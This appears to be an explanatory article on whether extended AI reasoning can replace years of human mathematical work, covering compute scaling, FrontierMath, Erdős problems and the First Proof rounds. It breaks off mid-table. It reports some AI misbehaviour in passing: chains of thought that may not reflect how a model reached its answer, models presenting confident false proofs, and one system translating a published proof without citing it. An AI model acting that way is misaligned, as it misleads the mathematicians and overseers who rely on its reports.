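# Extended AI reasoning over hours as a substitute for years of human thought

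## What long thinking is and what it would have to replace

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers a question. OpenAI released the first well-known one, o1, in September 2024, and developers such as DeepSeek soon followed. By the autumn of 2026, runs lasting from an hour to a few days had settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. For example, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented an internal system's proof on a question about fluid motion that had been open for roughly 90 years.

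Such a result could be described as days of machine thinking in place of 90 years of human thought. Whether that is fair depends on what a model does during those days and what mathematicians were doing over the 90 years.

### How a reasoning model works

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it, and repeats the computation on the longer text. Each token's probability depends on everything before it, so the probability of a whole passage following a question x is P(t₁ | x) × P(t₂ | x, t₁) × P(t₃ | x, t₁, t₂) and so on.

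A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, which is text for its own use, before it writes an answer. In the chain it can try an approach, find that it leads nowhere, go back and try another. The model does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a longer chain gives it more computation and somewhere to keep intermediate results.

Developers often start by training the model to imitate worked solutions. They then use reinforcement learning. The model writes many chains for the same question, a program checks the final answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the chains with right answers more probable. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) says this "reinforces any reasoning trace z that yields a correct answer". Nobody has to specify what good reasoning looks like. Checking a step or starting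 over becomes more common if chains that include it reach right answers more often.

The method needs questions whose answers a program can check. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models. *SARL* (2026) describes the same dependence as a bottleneck, because questions in many subjects have no agreed answer to check against.

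Rewarding a model for its final answer also places no direct requirement on its written reasoning. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) cut chains of thought progressively shorter and measured how much the model's answer changed. If the answer barely changes, the missing text did little to produce it. The paper found that rewarding correct answers did not ensure that the written reasoning affected the answer or that a reader could check it. A chain of thought is useful evidence of how a model reached a result, but weaker evidence than a mathematician's notebook.

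Developers finish this training before the model is used, and the weights then stay fixed however long it thinks. Anything the model works out during a run exists only as text, in the chain or in files that it saves. The context window limits how much text a model can take in at once, and long runs get past this limit by compaction, which replaces earlier working with a summary. If nobody keeps the text, the run leaves the model unchanged, whereas a year of failing at a problem changes a mathematician.

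### Hours, tokens and agents

"Three hours of thinking" can mean different things. Clock hours are the time from start to finish, which depends on how fast the hardware is. The number of tokens measures how much text the model writes, which is closer to the amount of work done. An agent is a model that acts over many steps with tools such as code or search. When many agents run at once, their time can be counted in agent-hours, so ten agents working for one hour make ten agent-hours.

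Total agent time can far exceed clock time. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest...* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes proof over 88 hours. That is at most 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of nonstop work. A person working 2,000 hours a year would need 440 years to work that many hours.

Companies also report in their own units. In OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, an October 2026 release of results, the average result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. This figure measures computation, so it doesn't show how long anyone waited. For an earlier set of ten results, OpenAI instead gave a price of roughly $2,000 of tokens at the rates for another of its models, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

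Whether the work is serial or parallel also matters. Serial work builds each step on the last, while parallel work runs many attempts or agents side by side. Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) showed in *Let Me Think!* that for some problems, one long chain of reasoning can match exponentially many short ones. Their problems involve deciding whether a network connects two points. Roughly speaking, a chain has to follow the links one after another, and one that stops halfway can only guess, so a vote among a thousand such chains only combines guesses.

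Other experiments favour running several chains of thought in parallel. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) found that, with a budget of 16,000 tokens, several separate chains were around 22% more accurate than one chain that the researchers had pushed to keep going, and 47% more accurate than a single chain lengthened in another way. The models were small and the questions came from school and competition mathematics. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports the opposite for long step-by-step tasks. Voting among short answers helped only a little there, and did much worse than a chain of thought with the same number of tokens.

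Differences between the tasks probably explain most of this disagreement. More attempts help when a short chain can sometimes reach the answer, but mostly don't when each step needs the result of the one before. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) had already found that the best mix depends on how hard the question is, and that choosing the mix by difficulty could beat purely parallel sampling with as little as a quarter of the computation.

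Research involves both parallel and sequential work, since people can try rival approaches at the same time but must work through each one step by step. So a century of combined agent time is not much like a century of thinking by one mind. No agent in the Navier–Stokes run could have followed a line of thought for more than 88 hours, although a model writes far faster than a person.

### What fills a mathematician's years

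Ernest Ryu, an applied mathematician who has since joined OpenAI, described one case in detail in April 2026 on the OpenAI Podcast episode *What happens now that AI is good at math?* The problem concerned Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a famous algorithm for finding the minimum of a function. Mathematicians knew that it usually converges, but for 42 years nobody knew whether it always does. Ryu had spent more than 40 hours on the question without AI and failed to solve it. He then worked on it with ChatGPT for three evenings, four hours each, and found a proof.

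When asked, Ryu guessed that it would have taken a month without ChatGPT. That is only one person's guess, but it is a much better comparison than 42 years, so the twelve hours replaced perhaps a month of Ryu's work.

Much of such a month is spent on approaches that fail. Research "has never been a purely linear process", according to *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026). On the podcast, Ryu described thinking for a day, condensing the ideas into notes, and coming back the next day or the next week. Many months of this may produce a 30-page paper, and the thinking behind it is orders of magnitude longer.

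People spend some of the time learning. Ryu pointed out that when a useful theorem turns up in a field he has never studied, he has to study the field before he can use it. *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reproduces a page of a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that Tao covered in frustrated notes when he was young. By struggling through such papers, Tao learned how Bourgain thought, and he eventually sought out Bourgain's papers.

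Mathematicians also spend years finding the right definitions and questions. Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, call this "figuring out", by which they mean finding the language and concepts that make a confused situation open to inquiry. One of their examples is a seventeen-page handwritten letter from Robert Langlands to André Weil, which started a research programme that has since filled thousands of pages. Almost all possible definitions would interest nobody, so the achievement is picking one that turns out to matter. Hadari and Koberda also count failed investigations as part of the work, because an attempt that proves no theorem can still change which examples and conjectures people carry into the next attempt.

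Human research also involves conversation. Paul Erdős, who wrote about 1,500 papers, had no home and travelled between universities asking people questions. Sébastien Bubeck, the other OpenAI researcher on the podcast, compared working with ChatGPT to a professor working with a student, who takes a problem away, comes back with something, discusses it and leaves for another week.

For much of the time a problem is open, nobody is working on it, because mathematicians also teach, sleep and work on other things. Some of that time may be useful, since people come back to a problem with new ideas, but nobody can measure its contribution in hours of work.

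A problem posed 80 years ago and still open has not received 80 years of work. Ryu remarked that much research is so specialised that five living people might care about a given paper. Some problems listed as open have already been solved. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a database of Erdős's problems, and an entry marked open may have a solution that he has not come across. When OpenAI ran a model over the list in 2025, it returned ten answers, all of which were already in the literature.

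A problem's age can also understate the human effort spent on it. Generations of specialists have worked in parallel on the most famous problems, so their combined effort may come to many more years than the problems have existed.

### Measuring progress by length

OpenAI researchers often talk about progress in units of time. Alex Wei told Scientific American that one way to see a model's gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad is "in terms of how long tasks take". Bubeck uses "AGI time" (artificial general intelligence time) to mean the length of human thinking that a model can mimic. By his estimate, this grew from seconds to days in four years and was somewhere between days and a week in April 2026. The next aim was weeks or months.

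AGI time measures how long a human would take to do the same work. A model may do a week's worth of a researcher's thinking in a morning, and on faster hardware it would finish sooner, but the AGI time would still be a week. Bubeck also spoke of models working alone for long periods, which is machine time, and the two are easy to confuse. Reliability connects the two, because one mistake can invalidate a whole proof, so a model benefits from longer thinking only if it can catch its own errors.

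Sceptics have also measured models by how long a task takes a person. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, an interview from early 2026, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that models could not do any task that takes a person six months. The results of that autumn made this claim out of date, at least if a task counts as done once the proof is correct.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

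That condition matters, because "hours of AI reasoning can replace years of human thought" could be any of three claims.

- **Same result.** Hours of machine work can yield a theorem that people would otherwise have needed years to prove. To test this one checks the proof, by expert reading or in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. How the model got there is irrelevant.
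- **Same kind of work.** The model tries and discards approaches, brings in methods from other fields and invents useful concepts, as a mathematician would. The evidence here is the record of the run, with the weakness already described: the written reasoning may not be what produced the answer. Bubeck himself left open whether recombining known pieces with "a little bit of thinking" can extend knowledge without limit.
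- **Same understanding.** The run leaves people able to explain the result, teach it and build on it.

Much of the debate among mathematicians is about understanding. Tao breaks problem solving into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it, having other mathematicians digest and accept it, and working it into the standard theory of the field. These used to advance together. Somebody who spent years on a hard problem usually developed a technique, trained students in it and could answer questions about it, so a solved problem was a decent sign that the later stages had happened or soon would. AI can speed up the first two stages without speeding up the other three. Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and he regards a proof that no human can explain as incomplete even after formal verification.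 *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), by the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, similarly upholds the norm that authors understand their argument, have verified it themselves and take responsibility for it.

However, understanding can come after a proof is found. Hadari and Koberda report that mathematicians responded to OpenAI's October release almost at once with seminars and expositions of their own. They also point out that a human author can produce a paper by mechanical manipulation, with little grasp of what it means. If people can learn from a finished machine proof what they would have learned by finding it, the third claim may come true after the first. The comparison should then include the hours people spend studying the proof. If some of that learning comes only from failed attempts, reading the proof will not fully replace them.

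### What to record about each run

Tao complains that most public evidence about AI and mathematics comes from uncontrolled conditions. Companies announce successes but not failures, and they often leave out the number of attempts, the human help, the computation and the overlap with earlier literature. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, asks authors to include a section on the tools and computing resources they used, and to try to credit the work that made a result possible. OpenAI disclosed some of this information in October, when it published ten summaries of its model's reasoning, estimates of computation and statistics on the number of problems attempted.

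Steering, the choices people make during a run, is especially easy to undercount. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to AI-assisted research, treats periodic human review and correction as integral to even its most autonomous workflow. Ryu's proof shows which facts a fair comparison needs and how many of them even a candid account can omit.

| Fact | Why it matters | Ryu's proof |
|---|---|---|
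| Thinking time | Clock hours and agent-hours can differ by a factor of thousands | 12 clock hours over three evenings, including Ryu's own reading and typing |
| Tokens or cost | Clock time hides the amount of computation | No figure |
| Steering | Human choices may have supplied the decisive turn | Ryu corrected mistakes and pushed towards approaches that seemed new |
| Earlier human work | A run may start close to the answer | Ryu's expertise in optimization and more than 40 hours of failed attempts |
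| Failed attempts | One success in one try means more than one in a thousand | ChatGPT made errors along the way; no count |
| What was new | Finding an old proof differs from finding a new one | A proof settling a question open for 42 years |

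## How much more thinking time buys: olympiad and FrontierMath results

OpenAI published its first figures on thinking time in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024), released together with o1. It plotted o1's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question contest for strong American high-school students, against test-time compute, the computation a model spends on answering. Accuracy rose steadily, but the compute axis was logarithmic. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI systems on abstract puzzles, noted that accuracy rose linearly as compute rose exponentially. ARC Prize's own test of o1 on 400 puzzles took 70 hours, while GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model that does not reason at length, finished in 30 minutes.

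OpenAI also gave o1's AIME scores for different numbers of attempts. With one attempt per problem, o1 averaged 74%, against 12% for GPT-4o. It scored 83% with a majority vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000 attempts. The gains over a single attempt came from parallel attempts, and the 93% score also came from a better way of choosing among them.

Choosing well which attempts to submit matters a great deal. In a programming olympiad, a version of o1 scored 213 points when it could submit 50 programs per problem. With 10,000 submissions it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. It needed no selection method in that case because the contest's tests identified the programs that worked.

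### What a logarithmic return means

The score is a + b × log₁₀(C), where C is the amount of computation and b is the number of points that each tenfold increase in C adds. A hypothetical model might score 40% after one minute of thinking, gain 10 points with each tenfold increase, and cost ten cents a minute.

| Thinking time per question | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 40% | $0.10 |
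| 10 minutes | 50% | $1 |
| 1 hour 40 minutes | 60% | $10 |
| 17 hours | 70% | $100 |
| 1 week | 80% | $1,000 |
| 10 weeks | 90% | $10,000 |
| 23 months | 100% | $100,000 |

The first ten points take nine extra minutes, and the last ten take more than a year and a half. Real curves usually flatten before they reach 100%, so the later rows, if anything, underestimate the time needed. This is why very long runs are expensive, and why improving the model can help more than waiting. If a new model needs a hundredth of the computation for the same score, it reaches the 17-hour result in ten minutes.

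The curve is an average over many questions. It can arise when difficulty is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, with as many questions needing one to ten minutes as ten to a hundred. Each tenfold increase in thinking time then solves the same number of additional questions. Someone with a single open problem doesn't know how much time it needs. If it needs 20 hours, a 19-hour run may return nothing, and if the model can't solve it at any length, a longer run only costs more. Still, $10,000 may be a reasonable price for one important theorem, though not for a homework question.

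### The 2025 olympiad

By July 2025, OpenAI had an experimental model that could think for hours instead of minutes. OpenAI gave it the six problems of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students. The model worked for two sessions of 4.5 hours, as the contestants do, without internet access or other tools. It solved five problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for a gold medal. According to Scientific American, 26 of the 630 contestants did better. A Google DeepMind system got the same score as OpenAI's model.

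The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that prediction markets had put the chance of an AI winning olympiad gold by the end of 2025 at under 20%, though on slightly stricter criteria.

Sheryl Hsu, one of the three OpenAI researchers on the project, said that the team increased thinking time from minutes to hours near the end and that this "gave surprising gains". But the team had also developed new training methods, and OpenAI didn't publish the same model's scores with less time. It also didn't disclose the cost per problem, and The Decoder saw hints that several agents may have worked together. Nine hours is therefore the clock time, and the amount of computation used is unknown. Tao made a similar point at the time by imagining students who take the same exam in a time-acceleration machine, where they experience months during the 4.5 hours.

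The model gave no answer to the sixth problem. Alex Wei, who led the work, counted this as progress, because earlier models often gave confident false answers to problems they could not solve. The sixth problem was also the hardest, rated 9 on a difficulty scale that Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses for contest problems. Of the other five, three rated 7 and two rated 8.

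Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that the January 2026 version of Gemini Deep Think, Google's system for hard reasoning, later solved the problem with simple prompting and a very large amount of computation. The problem had been public for six months by then, so they do not claim that the model had never seen it.

When Wei announced the olympiad result, he compared it with earlier benchmarks by how long a top human solver needs per problem: about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems; 1 minute for MATH, a harder set; 10 minutes for AIME; and 100 minutes for the IMO. Models had advanced through all four levels within a few years. A working year of 2,000 hours is 120,000 minutes, only about three more tenfold steps above the IMO.

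Like Bubeck's AGI time, the ladder counts human time and not computation. It also leaves out preparation, since a student who solves an olympiad problem in 100 minutes has usually trained for years. Olympiad problems also differ from research because the organisers picked ones that they knew had solutions and that a student could solve in one sitting, whereas a researcher often doesn't know whether a statement is true.

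Research mathematics also requires different knowledge. Feng and colleagues point out that olympiad solutions usually run to a few pages and use only standard high-school theorems, while a research paper may run to dozens of pages and depend on a large literature. They found that models had only a superficial grasp of advanced subjects, which more thinking time does not automatically fix.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

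Epoch AI built its FrontierMath benchmark to test models on harder mathematics. Its hardest part, Tier 4, originally had 50 research-level problems written by professional mathematicians, some of which would take an expert weeks to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro scored 13% in the autumn of 2025, solving six of the 48 problems that Epoch uses for testing. A second run also solved six, and the two runs together solved eight different problems.

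Scores then rose quickly. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Epoch has since replaced the first version of the test, so later scores are not strictly comparable. On the second version, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

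FrontierMath Tier 4 is now of little use for comparing the best models. According to the Chinese news report *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (量子位, 12 September 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, which could have given its models an advantage. Early results suggest it did not, since GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of those 28 problems and 10 of the 20 that Epoch had withheld.

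A solved FrontierMath problem may not replace all of an expert's work, because the benchmark only checks the final answer against a known one, and a model can score without proving anything. Jay Pantone, who wrote two Tier 4 problems, told Epoch that the models' solutions were valid but used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Another author thought models got his problem wrong because they made a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. He had needed a proof in his own research, and attempting one might have shown the models that the truth was more subtle. Experts spend some of their weeks on this kind of checking, which a model skips when it guesses correctly.

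These scores also reflect both longer thinking and better models. Successive models differ in training, tools and thinking time, and OpenAI lists each model's best score across all effort settings.

According to MindStudio, a software company summarising other reports, GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4 with reasoning and 83% with no chain of thought. If so, Astra answering immediately did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol at its best, and thinking added 15 percentage points. A year earlier, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% with long thinking. Most of the rise since then would therefore have come from what developers built into the models before anyone used them.

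Better models can also score higher in less time. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

### One model at several budgets

To measure the effect of thinking itself, researchers have to keep the model fixed and change the computation budget. Feng and colleagues did this with Deep Think, which explores several ideas in parallel and so lets researchers adjust the amount of computation. They ran it once per problem at each level, so they could not pick the best of several attempts. The model had no tools, and human experts graded the results.

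On 30 olympiad-level problems, accuracy rose substantially as computation increased by orders of magnitude, then levelled off. Luong and Mirrokni (2026) report in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* that the January 2026 version of Deep Think scored about 90% at best. Six months of improvements to the model had cut the computation needed to match the July 2025 version by a factor of roughly 100.

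PhD-level exercises were much harder. The January version scored 0% with the least computation. As computation increased, its score rose to 30%, fell, and then climbed to about 38%. Some of this unevenness is probably chance, because the model attempted each problem only once. Mathematicians who assessed the model said that its mistakes and hallucinations made it less useful for the longer arguments that research needs. Feng and colleagues concluded that giving the model more computation while it answers would not be enough.

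Aletheia is an agent built on top of Deep Think. One part writes a solution, a second checks it for flaws, and a third revises it. The cycle repeats until the checker approves or the attempts run out. Aletheia scored about 46% on the PhD-level exercises, more than Deep Think at any budget tested, and used less computation than Deep Think's largest runs. It answered fewer than 60% of the exercises, but more than 82% of those answers were correct. For a mathematician who has to check every proof by hand, this may be more useful than a higher score with more false proofs.

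More computation helped with at least one research question. Three mathematicians had submitted a problem to an internal Google test. It asked for the values of a family of constants called eigenweights, which the mathematicians already knew. At first no model could solve it. The attempts came closer as computation increased, until the version of Deep Think that won gold at the IMO found the answer. The mathematicians preferred its solution to their own and replaced the proofs in their paper.

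These curves measure total computation, much of it parallel, so they don't show what one line of thought gains by continuing for longer. Repeated runs don't show this either. In October 2025, Epoch AI compared many runs of different models on FrontierMath. Over 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 46% of the problems at least once, but only one of these had not been solved in any other run in the comparison. Over 16 runs, ChatGPT Agent solved 14 problems that no other system had solved, probably because it was the only one with web search. GPT-5.4 Pro, a better model, later scored 50% on the first three tiers, more than GPT-5 had reached through repeated attempts.

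All these problems had known answers. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, instead used 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose them from his database for their difficulty and interest, and would expect a human solution to any of them to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with no human help and limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

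OpenAI had not published Astra's prices, so the testing software charged it at an older model's rates, about half the true price. As a result, attempts that were supposed to stop at $300 actually cost $545 to $572. Nearly doubling the budget raised the number of solutions from two to three. The official score excludes the third solution, which cost $405.

Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts, some with larger budgets and different set-ups, and the total rose to five.

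| Erdős problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 | 27 and 84 hours |
| 74, on infinite networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 | 5 to 19 hours |
| 126, on the prime factors of sums | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 | 8 to 17 hours |
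| 548, on finding trees inside networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 | 20 hours |
| 571, on how many links a network can have while avoiding a pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 | 41 hours |

Problem 1 dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it "perhaps my first serious problem". Astra found a counterexample in 27 hours on one attempt and 84 hours on another. Even on problem 74, which it solved every time, the slowest attempt took almost four times as long as the fastest. A single published time is therefore only a rough guide to how long the model needs. These times also include writing the proof in Lean, which can take more work than finding the argument.

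All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run. Spending eleven times as much raised the number of solved problems from two to five, and the average cost per solved problem from about $10,000 to $44,000. Some of the money went on solving the same problems again, so these figures don't cleanly measure returns. Astra completed two to five attempts on each of 56 of the 63 conjectures that remained open, and none of these 172 attempts succeeded. Adamczewski and Bloom call for a systematic study of how the number of solutions grows with the budget and the number of attempts.

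First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI systems on research problems, offers a similar comparison from October. GPT-6 Astra answered 7 of 10 problems correctly for $36, or about $5 per correct answer. ProofCouncil, a system that organises many calls to the same model, answered 9 correctly for $1,888, which works out to about $926 for each additional correct answer. That is a small price for a result that a research group needs but a high one for a routine exercise.

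### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

In all these cases the extra computation helped, though by less and less. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models worse. In one question, they told the model that it had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant statements about probabilities or pieces of computer code, and then asked how many fruits it had, to which the correct answer was always two.

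The researchers either asked for a particular amount of thinking or let the model choose, in which case they collected five responses to each question and compared the shorter ones with the longer ones. Claude Opus 4 was nearly always right with little reasoning, but its accuracy on the mathematical distractors fell to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning grew. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest. OpenAI's o3 was steadier. In their written reasoning, models identified the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant details.

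In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their habits. With more reasoning, some shifted from sensible assumptions to relying on features that looked relevant but weren't. Including a few worked examples in the prompt largely corrected this. On logic-grid puzzles, longer responses were less accurate when models chose their own length, but this pattern mostly disappeared when the researchers set the reasoning budget.

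A model may write more because it is having trouble with the problem, so a long wrong answer doesn't prove that the length caused the error. The tests with requested budgets are better evidence of cause, and the effect was less widespread in those tests, though Claude Opus 4 still got worse at counting. Gema and colleagues built these tasks to find failures. On standard arithmetic benchmarks, they found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning.

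Some evidence suggests that the problem continued into 2026. *Lost in the Noise* (January 2026) repeated the comparison of shorter and longer responses on other tasks. Without distractors, longer reasoning went with better results on two tasks and worse results on two others. When the researchers added misleading material, longer responses were less accurate for every model and task they tested. The models again chose their own response lengths, so this comparison has the same weakness.

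Neither study covers the models of autumn 2026. OpenAI's published scores for GPT-6 Astra are the best at any effort setting, so they wouldn't reveal a drop at the highest setting. The Tier 4 scores with and without a chain of thought suggest that reasoning still helps Astra on hard mathematics, but they don't show whether reasoning for longer eventually lowers its scores.

For the Erdős problems, an attempt ends once a proof passes the Lean checker, so the model can't abandon a correct solution that it has already submitted. Until a proof passes, it can still waste the rest of its budget on a bad idea. Ordinary written mathematics has no such checker, and during a long run, failed approaches and mistaken claims pile up in the chain of thought and distract the model. Feng and colleagues suggest that a long chain of thought may make a wrong solution look better supported than it is. They found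 that when a model examined a finished solution separately from the thinking that had produced it, it could recognise flaws it had missed while writing.

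## First Proof and how errors build up in long arguments

A model can take a shortcut on FrontierMath and still score if its final answer is right, but every step of a proof has to be correct. First Proof, the project behind the October comparison above, began in February 2026 as a test of whether AI could write correct proofs for research questions. Eleven mathematicians posted ten questions from their own work, all of which they had solved without putting the answers online. They released the answers in encrypted form, to be unlocked about a week later.

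### Ten questions with unpublished answers

Models are very good at searching the literature, so a correct answer to a published question may show only that the model found the answer. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) therefore used questions whose answers had never appeared on the internet or in talks. Each had a proof of about five pages or less. Most were lemmas, smaller results proved on the way to a larger theorem, and many would not have merited their own paper. The organisers estimated that a typical mathematician might pose and answer a few such questions a year.

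Models could use web search, but the mathematical ideas had to come from the AI. Howlett (2026) reported in *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* that the rules barred human mathematical input or prodding.

The organisers first tried the questions on two public models, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, without follow-up conversation. Between them, the models produced confident proofs for all ten questions, but only those for questions 9 and 10 were correct. On question 6, GPT-5.2 Pro responded that it could not answer, while Gemini gave what it presented as a proof, with a very vague ending.

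Both successes were close to existing work. Question 9 extended a theorem that Joe Kileel, who posed the question, had published with two colleagues in 2024. On question 10, Tamara Kolda found that the model's method was faster than her own. She then searched the literature and found the method's main idea in an earlier paper that the model had not cited.

The failures took several forms. On question 2, the best attempt followed the same route as Paul Nelson's own proof until the last step, which was to show that a certain integral is not zero. That step relied on a supposedly standard result with a condition that can never hold. On Martin Hairer's question 1, a model started from a false statement and correctly derived a false conclusion from it. On question 8, Mohammed Abouzaid found the error in one attempt only after a careful reading. The argument relied on choosing separate regions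 around the edges and corners of a surface, although every edge ends at a corner.

Abouzaid thought the proofs of question 8 could be repaired with a lot of extra calculation. But Shmuel Weinberger showed that the models' general approach to question 7 could not work. The conclusion is false for some objects that have all the properties the proofs used, so finding the mistake in such a proof does not help to fix it.

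### What OpenAI submitted

OpenAI ran an unreleased model, still in training, on all ten questions and posted its attempts the weekend the organisers released the answers. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, first said that six had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), dated 20 February, lowered the number to five (questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10). OpenAI had withdrawn its claim about question 2 after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. Several other attempts were still under review.

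James Lee, the OpenAI researcher who tried the questions on the model, said an early version solved questions 9 and 10, the same two that the public models had answered. The other solutions came over the following days as training continued, so at least some of the improvement came from changes to the model's weights. OpenAI did not publish thinking times that would show what longer reasoning added.

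OpenAI's staff also steered the work. They sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising in earlier attempts. They asked it to expand or clarify some proofs after experts had commented, and passed text between the model and ChatGPT for checking, formatting and style. For some questions they picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI acknowledged that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. Suggesting a strategy comes close to the help that the rules excluded, and choosing among attempts filters out errors that the model didn't fix.

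The organisers did not grade the first round, so the figure of five out of ten is OpenAI's own estimate. An account from Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences describes some first-round solutions as nearly impossible to vet. It was also hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done alone.

### Two later rounds

For the second round, in June, the organisers ran every system themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human help. Thirty specialists then refereed the solutions without knowing which system had written them (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. An error counted as minor only if the referee was confident that a specialist could fix it and that nobody would need to check the fix. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems.

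| Round | Longest human proof allowed | Who ran the systems | Problems answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 5 pages | Organisers, in informal tests | Public models: 2 |
| June 2026 | 8 pages | Organisers | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro: 5; ProofCouncil: 7 |
| October 2026 | 12 pages | Organisers | GPT-6 Astra: 7; ProofCouncil: 9 |

The June scores in the table are inferred from First Proof's October announcement that both entrants had improved by two. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) put the best June score at six or seven. The problems were different each time, so the rise is only a rough measure of progress, although the permitted proofs were getting longer.

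The June round is especially useful for comparing machine and human time, because the contributors wrote down in advance how hard their problems had been. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro took 5.8 clock hours over the nine problems with recorded times, or about 40 minutes each. Problem 1 had taken its two authors several days, and solutions from three of the four systems passed. Problem 5, about an equation with random noise, had taken three mathematicians four to five weeks. One system solved it within the 24 hours, with a different approach that impressed the referees.

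Larry Guth solved Problem 4, a geometry problem, in about two weeks, spending a third of his working time on it, but no system made substantial progress. Running ProofCouncil on it cost $951, more than running any system on any other problem. So how long a problem takes a person is a poor guide to how long a model will need.

Problem 2 shows that a human time can also overstate the work an AI run replaces. Richard Schwartz adapted the problem from an old conjecture about paper Möbius bands, which he had proved after working on it off and on for about four years. Three systems produced passing solutions to the new version, all by translating his published proof. One of them reused his terminology and even his labels without citing him. Schwartz expected that a good graduate student who knew his proof could solve the new problem fairly quickly, so the runs replaced that student's work rather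 than his four years.

In October, the organisers began to penalise wrong answers, so that a system would do better to submit nothing than a bad proof. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct. Siege, an Anthropic entry built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined to answer five problems and got three of the other five right. The score was modest, but a mathematician checking its five proofs would have had only two bad ones to find.

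More computation did not always help. Humanize, which used Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, cost about $2,000 and made major errors on all ten problems. MerLean got four right, three fewer than GPT-6 Astra alone, although First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists Astra as one of MerLean's two base models. ProofCouncil, which combined Astra with several other models, did better than Astra alone, so how a system organises its calls matters a great deal.

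### The arithmetic of compounding error

Long arguments are hard to get right because each step adds another chance of error. Suppose an argument has n steps, a model gets each one right with probability p, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance that every step is right is then pⁿ. For 1,000 steps at 99% accuracy, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004% (roughly one in 23,000).

| Accuracy per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps | Length with a 50% chance of success |
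|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero | About 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% | About 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% | About 6,931 steps |

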